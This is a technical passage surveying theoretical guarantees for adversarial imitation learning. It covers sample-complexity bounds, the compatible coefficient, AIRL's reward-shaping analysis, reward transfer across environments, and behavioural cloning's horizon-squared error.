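d_R(π_E, π̂) − min over π of d_R(π_E, π) ≤ C B_r (√(log N) + √(log(1/δ)))/√(nT/ζ) + ε,

where π_E is the expert, C is a constant and N is the covering number of R at radius √(ζ/(nT)). The left side is the extra distance from the expert compared with the best available policy. If the expert's own policy is available, the subtracted term is zero.

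Dependence enters only through

ζ = (log(β₀T/δ)/β₁)^(1/α),

which is roughly the number of steps that must separate two parts of a recording before they count as independent. The effective sample size is therefore nT/ζ. Ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps count for almost the same as a hundred of 100 steps, because the length T affects ζ only through a logarithm.

### Cutting a trajectory into blocks

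The expert's mean reward, as estimated from the recordings, can be off by a different amount for each reward function in R. As in Zhang and colleagues' bound, the excess distance is at most ε plus twice the largest of these errors.

To bound the error for one trajectory, Chen and colleagues use a technique that the statistician Bin Yu published in 1994. They cut the T steps into 2m blocks of length b and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones, so that any two odd blocks have at least b steps between them. Replacing the odd blocks with independent blocks of the same kind changes the probability of any event by at most (m − 1)β(b), which is tiny if b is large. The same holds for the even blocks. The error over the whole trajectory is at most the average of the errors over the odd and even blocks, so it can exceed a given level only if at least one of those two errors does.

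With independent blocks, we can apply McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity strays from its average when no single input can change it much. Here, replacing one block changes the largest error by at most 2B_r/m. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) had already combined independent blocks with this inequality for other learning algorithms. The average of the largest error is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of R on the blocks. Chen and colleagues bound this complexity by the complexity on m points, one from each block, so averaging over the other b − 1 points in each block does not tighten their bound.

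Longer blocks are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them. Chen and colleagues choose

b = (log(4β₀T/δ)/β₁)^(1/α),

which keeps the total cost of the replacements below δ/2. In the lane example with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, b is 123 and only 40 odd blocks remain. The proof's explicit constants include a confidence term of

12B_r √(log(8/δ)/(2m)),

which is about 3.0 for rewards between −1 and 1. No distance on that scale can exceed 2, so the guarantee is empty. Bringing this one term down to 1 would take about 106,000 steps.

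The same recording was worth 526 independent observations for estimating a single average, so 40 is very pessimistic. Other block arguments lose data in the same way. *Multi-distance Support Matrix Machines* (2018) notes that its bound for a classifier converges more slowly on mixing data than on independent data, because the number of blocks replaces the number of points. In practice, there is a further obstacle. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) points out that mixing coefficients cannot be calculated from data, so nobody can work out ζ from a human driver's recordings. Theorem 1 shows how the error shrinks as recordings accumulate, but a designer can't use it to work out how many to collect.

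### Kernel and neural network rewards

Chen and colleagues apply the theorem to two kinds of reward. In the kernel version the reward is θ · g(s, a), where g computes q fixed features and only the weights θ are trained. One choice for g is a set of random Fourier features, which are waves with random frequencies. If θ has length at most B_θ and g changes at a rate of at most ρ_g, the leading part of the error is of order

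ρ_g B_θ √(q log(ρ_g B_θ √(nT/ζ)))/√(nT/ζ).

The factor √q comes from covering a q-dimensional ball of weights, and it can be avoided. For linear functions whose weight vectors have bounded norm, Rademacher complexity doesn't depend on the number of features. The proof of Theorem 1 uses Rademacher complexity before it introduces the covering number, so bounding the complexity directly at that step removes both √q and the logarithm. With 1,000 features, the leading term becomes more than 30 times smaller, ignoring constants.

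For a ReLU network with D layers of width at most d, Chen and colleagues require each weight matrix to have spectral norm at most 1, which means that it never lengthens a vector. The leading part of the error is then of order

√(d²D log(D√(d nT/ζ)))/√(nT/ζ).

Since d²D is roughly the number of weights, this result matches Arora and colleagues' finding that the required sample grows in proportion to the size of the network, except that it counts blocks instead of independent points. For three layers of width 100 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 3 million blocks, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the lane example, that would be hundreds of millions of steps. Chen and colleagues' experiments used 500 demonstrations per task and tested how training converges, so they don't show how the error depends on n or T.

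### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Xu and colleagues use discounted occupancy measures and assume m independent state-action pairs from the expert and m from the learner, with empirical distributions ρ̂_E and ρ̂_π. They also assume that the discriminators' outputs are at most Δ in absolute value. Their Lemma 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true neural network distance between the expert and the learned policy is at most the sum of three errors.

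| Error | Expression |
|---|---|
| Policy approximation | min over π of d(ρ̂_E, ρ̂_π) |
| Estimation | 2R̂_E + 2R̂_π̂ + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m) |
| Optimisation | ε̂ |

Here R̂_E and R̂_π̂ are the Rademacher complexities of the discriminator class on the expert's sample and on the learned policy's sample.

The approximation error is the smallest measured distance that any policy in the class could reach. It is large when the policy network is too small to imitate the expert. It also depends on the samples drawn, because both distributions being compared are samples. Even if the class contains the expert's own policy, two separate samples from the expert differ, so the error need not be zero. The corresponding term in Chen and colleagues' theorem uses the true distributions, so it is zero in that case.

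The optimisation error ε̂ is the gap between the measured distance that training reaches and the smallest one possible. Lemma 2 takes ε̂ as given, as Theorem 1 does ε.

The estimation error comes from having finite samples. With outputs bounded by 1, δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000, its last part alone is

12√(log 40/10,000) ≈ 0.23,

on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 5.3 million pairs. For the 200 or so pairs from which GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah, it is 1.63, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing in a case where the method worked.

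Much of the 0.23 comes from the method of proof. Two thirds of the constant 12 is there because the bound uses a complexity measured on the sample instead of its average over all samples. If the average complexity is known, the same argument gives about 0.05. Even if it isn't known, the published proof supports √(log(4/δ)/(2m)) in place of √(log(2/δ)/m), which lowers 0.23 to 0.18. An earlier version of the bound, in Xu, Li and Yu's *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019), has a confidence term of 0.05 for the same numbers, but it leaves out the learner's sampling error.

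Lemma 2's proof treats the learner's m pairs as draws from a policy fixed beforehand. If training instead tries a thousand equally good policies and keeps the one whose sample happens to look most like the demonstrations, sampling error makes the measured distance too low. Drawing a fresh sample from the final policy corrects this, and Arora and colleagues' theorem also requires such a sample.

Zhou and colleagues handle the two sources separately. Their algorithm collects one new trajectory from each policy. For the reused demonstrations, they prove a bound that holds for all pairs of rewards in the class at once, so it also covers a learned reward that depends on those demonstrations.

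### Depth and weight norms

The complexities R̂_E and R̂_π̂ depend on the discriminator network. Xu and colleagues bound them, for ReLU networks with L layers, through a quantity proportional to

L^(3/2) × b_s^(L−1) × b_n,

where b_s limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix and b_n limits the sum of the lengths of its rows. The effect of depth depends on b_s. Going from three layers to six with the same b_n multiplies the quantity by 2.8 if b_s is 1 and by about 23 if b_s is 2. If b_s is one half, the quantity falls to about a third of its former value, because each extra layer shrinks its input.

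Xu and colleagues then state that this part of the error falls roughly as 1/m, which is too fast. *Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward* (2019) uses the same network bound but keeps a factor for the overall size of the data, the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all inputs. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, that factor is 100. The factor grows as √m, so the complexity falls only as 1/√m, like the confidence term.

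In Xu and colleagues' experiments, removing layers from the discriminator made no clear difference to GAIL, but a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, which favours functions that change slowly, mattered. On three MuJoCo tasks with γ = 0.999, penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 worked better than 0 or 10. This fits the idea that a discriminator can be too complex or too simple. But the penalty also gives the policy a smoother reward to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from better estimation of the distance.

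### What one demonstration is worth

The two bounds have the same 1/√(sample size) form, but they count the sample differently.

| | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of data | n trajectories of T steps, worth nT/ζ blocks | m state-action pairs |
| Independence | Between trajectories; dependence within each fades exponentially | Between all pairs |
| Kind of value | Long-run average reward | Discounted total reward |
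| Learner's distribution | Known exactly | Estimated from m pairs |

Chen and colleagues use an infinite horizon, and their bound improves with both the number and the length of the trajectories. Xu and colleagues incorrectly describe this work as a finite-horizon analysis of how many trajectories are enough.

Independent pairs take many expert steps to collect. Drawing one from the discounted occupancy measure means running the expert, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and keeping only the last pair. With γ = 0.99 this takes 100 steps on average, so 10,000 independent pairs require 10,000 runs and about a million steps. Real datasets instead keep every step, or every few steps, of a handful of runs. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave GAIL three demonstrations of 1,000 steps. Their confidence term is 0.42 if m counts the steps (m = 3,000), but 13 if it counts the demonstrations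 (m = 3).

The right number between those extremes depends on the expert. For the driver who changes lane now and then, 10,000 steps carry as much information as 526 independent observations, and setting m = 526 raises the confidence term from 0.23 to 1.0. Keeping only every twentieth step, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did, would leave 500 pairs, equivalent to about 390 independent ones. Thinning discards 95 per cent of the data but only a quarter of the information, and it brings the number of pairs much closer to the number of independent observations.

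Other experts break both sets of assumptions. Suppose a driver picks one of two roads at random at the start and stays on it. Ten recordings of 1,000 steps each contain only ten observations of that choice, so the estimated share of each road has a typical error of 0.16, however long the recordings are. By contrast, if a robot repeats exactly the same 50-step gait, any 50 consecutive steps give its long-run averages exactly, even though Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The robot's position in the cycle always depends on where it started, so its mixing coefficient never approaches zero.

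Discounting adds a further mismatch. With γ = 0.9, which Xu and colleagues also tested, the first 100 steps carry more than 99.99 per cent of the weight in the occupancy measure, so pooling all 1,000 steps of a recording equally estimates a different distribution. Their claim that the theory explains why GAIL works with incomplete trajectories also needs qualifying. The distance ignores the order of the pairs, so dropping pairs at random only reduces the sample size, but cutting every recording short does harm because the later states never appear.

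Counting whole demonstrations is safer because it needs no mixing assumption. Averaging a discriminator over each of n separate demonstrations, with the appropriate discount weights, gives n independent numbers, so the expert's half of Lemma 2 holds with n in place of m. This wastes information when recordings are long, but it is better than counting blocks when T is smaller than ζ, since nT/ζ is then less than n. Theories of episodic tasks often count this way. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in d features, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists an expert sample complexity of order H²d/ε², where ε is the error in total reward. This matches an error of about √(d/n) per step, added up over H steps.

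Zhou and colleagues obtain an error that falls as 1/n, but for a different objective that subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared reward. Suppose a single discriminator with mean square 1 is scaled by a factor c, and its sample means differ by x although the true means are equal. Without a penalty and with c at most 1, the measured distance is |x|. Subtracting c²/2 and choosing the c that maximises the result gives x²/2. If x is 0.01, roughly the gap expected from 10,000 independent observations, the spurious distance drops from 0.01 to 0.00005. But a real difference of 0.01 shrinks by the same amount, so small differences are no easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues accordingly state that their faster rate does not directly carry over to the ordinary value gap.

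## From a small distance to a small loss of reward

A learner can accurately estimate its distance from the expert and still perform badly. Suppose the discriminator class contains only constant functions. A constant has the same mean under every occupancy measure, so the distance between any two policies is zero, and the learner needs no demonstrations to estimate it. A car that drives onto the verge and stays there would be at distance zero from an expert who never leaves the lane. Xu and colleagues use the extreme case of constant discriminators to warn that a small neural network distance does not guarantee a small value gap. A guarantee also has to connect the discriminators to the true reward.

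### The compatible coefficient

Suppose the true reward equals a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant,

r = c₀ + c₁D₁ + … + cₙDₙ.

The compatible coefficient, written ‖r‖, is the smallest value of |c₁| + … + |cₙ| over all such sums. The constant c₀ is not counted, because adding the same amount to every reward raises the expert's value and the learner's value equally. The coefficient measures total weight, so a reward equal to ten times a single discriminator can have a coefficient of 10. Xu and colleagues adapted the definition from Zhang and colleagues' 2017 work on image generators, and both papers loosely describe the coefficient as the number of discriminators needed to build the reward.

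In the earlier example with three state-action pairs, the expert visits the pairs with frequencies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the learner with frequencies (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the true reward is 1 on pairs 1 and 2 and 0 on pair 3, the expert earns 1 per step and the learner 0.75. If the class has only two discriminators, D₁, which is 1 on pair 1 and 0 elsewhere, and D₂, which is 1 on pair 2 and 0 elsewhere, the reward can only be built as D₁ + D₂, so the coefficient is 2. The mean of D₁ is the same for both policies and the mean of D₂ differs by 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. The coefficient times the distance is 0.5, twice the true gap of 0.25.

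Adding D₃, which is 1 on pair 3 and 0 elsewhere, lowers the coefficient to 1, because the reward is 1 − D₃. The distance is still 0.25, so the product of the two is now 0.25, which equals the true gap.

The coefficient is meaningful only relative to the scale of the discriminators' outputs. Halving all the outputs doubles the coefficient and halves the distance, so their product is unchanged.

### Deriving the bound on the value gap

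Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues follows from the definition in a few lines. Let d be the neural network distance between the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E and the learned policy's occupancy measure ρ_π̂.

1. The value identity gives J(π_E) − J(π̂) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π̂) r.
2. Substitute the weighted sum for r. Both occupancy measures sum to 1, so c₀ cancels. What remains is 1/(1 − γ) × Σ cᵢ × (mean of Dᵢ under the expert − mean of Dᵢ under the learner).
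3. Replacing every term by its absolute value can only increase the sum, so the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) × Σ |cᵢ| × |difference in the mean of Dᵢ|.
4. The distance d is the largest such difference over the whole class, so the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) × (Σ |cᵢ|) × d.
5. This holds for every way of writing r, including the one with the smallest total weight, so the gap is at most ‖r‖ × d/(1 − γ).
6. With probability at least 1 − δ, Lemma 2 limits d to the sum of the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors from the previous section. Therefore

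J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ ‖r‖/(1 − γ) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error).

Only the last step is probabilistic. The bound depends on the reward only through ‖r‖, so a single trained policy has a guarantee for every reward that can be built from the discriminators. This matters because the learner never sees the true reward.

Step 4 requires a condition that Xu and colleagues leave out. They define the distance as the largest value of "expert minus learner", without an absolute value, and assume only that the class contains the zero function. If the class consists of zero and D₃, and the mean of D₃ is 0 for the expert and 0.25 for the learner, the distance is zero, but the learner loses 0.25 per step under the reward −D₃. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the class contains −D whenever it contains D. A network with a sigmoid output meets an equivalent condition,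 since reversing the signs in its last layer turns D into 1 − D.

No coefficient is necessary when the discriminator is unlimited. If all rewards lie between −R and R, Xu and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2√2 R/(1 − γ) times the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the three-pair example, with R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 93, although no such reward could produce a gap larger than 50. The more serious drawback is that a finite sample may provide almost no information about the ideal divergence.

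### What a richer class costs

Adding discriminators can only lower the coefficient and raise the estimation error. Sometimes the reduction is large and the increase small. In the example, adding D₃ halved the coefficient and enlarged the class from four functions to six, counting each discriminator and its negative. A standard bound on the Rademacher complexity of a finite class grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of functions, so this bound rose by only 14 per cent.

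Other ways of enlarging the discriminator class do not improve the bound. Suppose single-neuron discriminators are replaced with all weighted sums of them in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 50. The coefficient falls to a fiftieth of its old value, but the distance and its estimation error both grow by a factor of 50, so the bound does not change. A larger network helps only if it contains functions that are close to the reward and that the smaller class could reproduce only with a large total weight.

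The ideal class would contain only the true reward and its negative. Its coefficient would be 1 and its estimation error very small, but a designer who knew the true reward would have little need for imitation learning. At the other extreme, the class of all functions with values between 0 and 1 has a coefficient of at most 1 for any reward in that range, but its distance is impractical to estimate in a large environment. The theorem can't identify the best class between these extremes, because ‖r‖ depends on the unknown reward.

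### Rewards outside the span

If no weighted sum of discriminators equals the reward, the coefficient is infinite and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues have a weaker result that still applies. Let e(w) be the smallest error, at the worst state-action pair, with which sums of total weight at most w can approximate the reward. The approximation contributes at most w × d to the gap per step. The leftover part of the reward is never larger than e(w), so its mean can differ between the two policies by at most 2e(w). The value gap is therefore at most

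1/(1 − γ) × min over w of { 2e(w) + w × d }.

Suppose the error shrinks as e(w) = 1/w. For d = 0.02 the best choice is w = 10, which gives a gap of 0.4 per step. For d = 0.0002 it is w = 100, which gives 0.04. Making the distance a hundred times smaller makes the guaranteed gap only ten times smaller.

Sometimes e(w) does not shrink to zero. If it never falls below 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound cannot go below 2 units of reward, however many demonstrations the learner has. The bound can be much larger if the discriminator lacks an input that affects the reward. Suppose the reward is 0 for tailgating and 1 otherwise, but the discriminator's inputs omit the distance to the car in front. If none of its other inputs reveal tailgating, its best approximation is a constant 0.5, with an error of 0.5. The bound is then 100, which is the maximum possible total reward.

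### A loss of 23 out of 100

Suppose the discriminators' outputs lie between 0 and 1 and one of them is the true reward, so the coefficient is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, no policy's value exceeds 100. For 10,000 independent pairs from each policy and 95 per cent confidence, the last part of the estimation error in Lemma 2 was 0.23. Theorem 2 multiplies it by 100, so this part alone allows a loss of about 23 units of reward. The Rademacher complexities and the other two errors add to the bound. With a coefficient of 5, the same part would allow a loss of 115, which is more than the maximum value of 100, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

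GAIL did better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Xu and colleagues gave it three demonstrations of 1,000 steps on each of three MuJoCo tasks, with γ = 0.999. The learned policies lost about 19 per cent of the expert's discounted value on HalfCheetah, 2 per cent on Hopper and 8 per cent on Walker. Even if all 3,000 steps counted as independent, the corresponding part of the bound would allow a loss of 42 per cent of the largest possible value.

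A bound this loose cannot predict a score or show that one algorithm is better than another. It is more useful for diagnosis, because any loss must come from one of a few sources. If the measured distance stays large, the policy network may be too small or training may have stalled. If the distance is small on the training demonstrations but large on new ones, the discriminator has overfitted the training demonstrations. If it is small on both and the learner still performs badly, the discriminators do not detect something that the reward depends on. The bound also does not include the number of states or actions, so the method could plausibly work in environments too large to enumerate.

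### The gradient penalty

In the gradient-penalty experiment from the previous section, GAIL did better with moderate penalty weights λ than with 0 or 10. The penalty adds λ times the average of (‖∇D‖ − 1)² to the training loss, where ‖∇D‖ measures how steeply the output changes with the input, so it favours slopes near 1. Xu and colleagues interpret the result as the penalty shrinking the set of candidate functions, which reduces the estimation error. Under this interpretation, λ = 10 shrinks the set too far and raises the coefficient.

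The evidence for this reading is thin. Each learning curve averages only three random seeds and plots the true reward, which depends on all the sources of error together. Measuring the distance on held-out demonstrations would have shown whether the estimation error fell. The penalty also acts partly on the discriminator's scale, and changing the scale alone does not change the bound. The best λ seems to depend on the loss function too, since Xu and colleagues report that λ = 10 worked well for their Wasserstein version of GAIL.

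### Imitating the environment

Xu and colleagues also use adversarial imitation to learn a model of the environment. Model-based reinforcement learning fits a transition model to recorded experience, then evaluates or trains policies inside that model. A transition model maps a state and an action to a next state, much as a policy maps a state to an action, so the same training loop works for both. A fixed data-collecting policy runs in the learned model. A discriminator compares the resulting triples (s, a, s′) with triples from the real environment, and its output becomes the model's reward.

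Suppose the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of triples is at most ε_m. Suppose also that a policy π differs from the data-collecting policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε_π in every state. Then the value of π in the model differs from its real value by at most

2√2 R/(1 − γ) × √ε_m + 2√2 R/(1 − γ)² × √ε_π.

If the program instead learns the model by cloning, which minimises the one-step prediction error, the ε_m term also contains (1 − γ)². Adversarial training thus removes one factor of the effective horizon from the model's error term.

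It doesn't help with the ε_π term, which is large even when the policy changes only slightly. Suppose γ is 0.99, R is 1, and the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. For a new policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, the ε_π term is already 200, the largest error possible. The bound is therefore informative only for policies very close to the one that collected the data.

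The experiments stay within that limit. Xu and colleagues trained models of three MuJoCo tasks from 20 trajectories each and compared the data-collecting policy's value in the model with its value in the actual environment. The adversarial models had smaller errors than the cloned ones on all three tasks. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a new policy trained inside the model would also do well in the actual environment, which is the usual reason for building a model.

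### When the environment changes

Theorem 2 holds only while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The crosswind in the opening section cut one learner's value from 100 to 50.25, even though that learner had matched the expert exactly in still air.

One remedy is to carry over a reward instead of a policy, and train a new policy on it in the new environment. GAIL's final reward is no use for this, because it is constant over the expert's behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to leave a usable reward behind. Its discriminator has the form

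D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a trained function and π(a | s) is the learner's own probability for the action, which the program can simply compute. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π(a | s). Maximising it means collecting as much f as possible while keeping the policy's entropy high.

When the learner matches the expert, D is one half, as in GAIL, but here that implies exp(f) = π_E(a | s). If the expert steers left with probability 0.9 and right otherwise, f is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right. So f still reflects the expert's preferences even though the discriminator's output is constant.

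Those preferences are a poor reward in a changed environment, because they concern the expert's actions rather than what the actions achieve. Fu and colleagues trace the difficulty to a 1999 result on reward shaping by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change the best policy, where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential. The discounted additions along a trajectory cancel except for −Φ(s₀), so every policy's value from a given starting state shifts by the same amount. Demonstrations are therefore equally consistent with the shaped reward and the original.

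The car with two states shows the harm. Its true reward is 1 in the lane and 0 on the verge. Let Φ take the same values, with γ = 0.99. The shaped reward is then 0.99 for every left turn, wherever the car is, and 0 for every right turn. Both rewards explain an expert who always goes left. Now suppose the steering is reversed, so that left leads to the verge and right to the lane. A policy trained on the true reward steers right and earns 100. A policy trained on the shaped reward keeps steering left, leaves the lane after one step and earns 1.

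### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's solution is to split f into two networks,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the current state, so it cannot reward left turns directly. The function h can represent the shaping, and the program discards h after training. Fu and colleagues prove that in the ideal optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. Gleave and Toyer restate the result with its demanding conditions.

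- The true reward depends only on the state. A reward that charges for motor effort doesn't qualify.
- The expert is optimal in the maximum causal entropy sense, and f has reached its ideal optimum.
- Transitions are deterministic. The ideal f is log π_E(a | s), which doesn't vary with the next state. If one action can lead to several next states, γh(s′) generally does vary, so the two-part form cannot equal the ideal f.
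- The environment is decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.

The car meets the last condition because it can reach both the lane and the verge from the lane, but a robot whose states alternate strictly between day and night does not. For this robot, adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 0.99 from the reward of every night state is a form of shaping, so the demonstrations cannot rule it out. In a new environment where the robot could prolong the day, a policy trained on that reward might do so just to collect the added reward.

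Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. With this restriction, AIRL can perform worse when the environment doesn't change. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,840 for a version whose reward could also depend on actions and 1,811 for the expert.

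### The transfer experiments

In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues then replaced the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on a learned state-action reward was barely better than random.

They then tried two continuous tasks. In a maze, the learner had to go left around a wall during training and right during the test. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently, because the other methods kept heading for the blocked path. In the other task, a simulated four-legged ant learned to run, then had its two front legs disabled and shrunk for the test. With AIRL's reward it learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, and scored 130. GAIL's original policy scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the recovered reward achieved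 about 41 per cent of that score, well short of the "optimal or near-optimal behavior" that the paper claims for its transfer tests.

The comparison with GAIL is also uneven. The AIRL policy was trained in the altered environment, while the GAIL policy was tested there without any training in it. Fu and colleagues also made g a linear function on the continuous tasks, but used a neural network for the rewards of GAN-GCL, a rival method that scores whole trajectories. A linear reward can encode fewer quirks of the training environment, so its simplicity may explain some of the transfer.

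### Objections to the recovery theorem

One of Fu and colleagues' theorems is false as stated because it omits the requirement that transitions be deterministic. Suppose the road is so icy that steering has no effect, and either action puts the car in the lane or on the verge with equal probability. All states are linked, so the environment is decomposable. But the expert steers at random under every state-only reward, so the demonstrations contain no information about which reward is true.

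*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that AIRL can fail in decomposable environments, and replaces decomposability with a different condition. Let P be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I the identity matrix. The condition is that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) use the same condition in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy it, and conclude that the dynamics rarely prevent AIRL from recovering the reward.

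The icy road also satisfies this condition, so the condition cannot be sufficient. The proof shows that the potential must be constant when the error in the recovered reward is zero, but this conclusion is then extended to an arbitrary error without justification.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also give practical advice that doesn't depend on their proof. They cite several later studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithm used within AIRL. They recommend using an algorithm that learns only from fresh data to recover the reward, then one that reuses old data to train in the new environment. They report that this combination improved transfer considerably on versions of the maze and ant tasks.

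Rewards that may depend on the next state raise a broader objection. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B has the same mean as a reward of one half for reaching either, so the expert behaves identically under both. If the action always leads to B in a new environment, the first reward has a mean of 0 and the second still has a mean of one half. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, this kind of ambiguity rules out guaranteed transfer to any different dynamics. AIRL is exempt only because it assumes that the reward depends on the current state alone. The paper also finds that ambiguity from shaping prevents guaranteed transfer to a different discount factor.

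### Demonstrations from several environments

Observing experts who pursue the same reward under different dynamics can also remove the ambiguity. The demonstrations in each environment are consistent with a set of shaped rewards, and the true reward must belong to every set. If the experts' policies are known exactly, two suitable environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

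That result can be badly misleading when the policies are known only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states. In one environment actions have no effect, as on the icy road, and in the other they have a very slight effect. The negative of the true reward then explains one expert perfectly and the other almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on this negated reward moves to the wrong state.

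Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger spaces. Each environment's space is the set of shaping terms that leave behaviour there unchanged. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in any environment. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times ε̂/sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second angle. For small angles, halving θ roughly quadruples the bound.

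With the usual entropy, the constant contains a factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where τ is the weight on entropy. This factor is about 485 million for R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. In grid-world tests with 1,000 to a million demonstrations, transfer improved as the angle grew, as the theory predicts, but the constant is too large to be useful. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough to the original.

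Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates. After a warm-up, it picks the dynamics it expects to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no influence on behaviour in any of the training environments, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

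Their tests used random environments with 20 states and 100 demonstrations per method. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100, for two collections of ten training environments. The environments in one collection all differ from each other by similar amounts, while those in the other differ irregularly.

| Method | Training environments | Even differences | Irregular differences |
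|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

GAIL comes last, but Villin and colleagues tested it by training a new policy on its learned reward in each unseen environment, whereas they reused cloning's policy directly. GAIL's learned reward is unlikely to be informative once training has succeeded. The results therefore confirm that GAIL's discriminator is a bad reward to use in new environments, but they don't show how well its original policy would have transferred. The baselines did not include AIRL.

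The theory assumes finitely many states and a reward that is linear in known features, so it does not cover the simulated ant. One finding may well carry over to larger problems. In a set of 100 random mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100, and it often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

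## Why a single long demonstration can be enough

GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah with four short recordings, and later adversarial methods have come close to the expert on similar tasks with only one. Cloning usually fails with so little data. Its value gap can grow with the square of the horizon, while the gap of a method that matches occupancy measures grows only in proportion to the horizon. This difference is the classical explanation, but it doesn't account for success with one demonstration. A 2022 analysis explains that success for environments in which a wrong action has permanent consequences.

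### Where the square of the horizon comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the quadratic bound for cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert at a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. An episode of H steps then contains about εH disagreements. Each can lose the learner the reward from all remaining steps, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the gap in expected total reward is at most εH², or H if that is smaller.

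The 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues extends this to discounted rewards. Let e be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. One wrong action can alter every state that follows, so the total variation distance between the occupancy measures can be as large as e/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −R and R, the value gap is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times that second distance. Cloning controls only e, so its bound contains both factors:

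2Re/(1 − γ)².

An adversarial method makes the distance between occupancy measures small directly, so its bound contains only one.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the quadratic bound with a three-state example. From the starting state, one action leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state with a reward of −1 per step. The expert picks the first action with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. For γ = 0.99, their values are 79.2 and 69.3, a gap of 9.9.

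| Quantity | Size in the example | Multiplier for R = 1 | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement over actions | 0.0005 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Distance between occupancy measures | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |

The two bounds agree because they use different measures of the difference between the same two policies. The policies differ only at the first step, which carries a hundredth of the discounted weight, so their average disagreement over the expert's states is tiny. The difference between their occupancy measures is larger because it also includes the states that step leads to. A linear bound is therefore an advantage only if the adversarial learner can make this larger difference small. Xu and colleagues say that the result does not make GAIL better than cloning overall.

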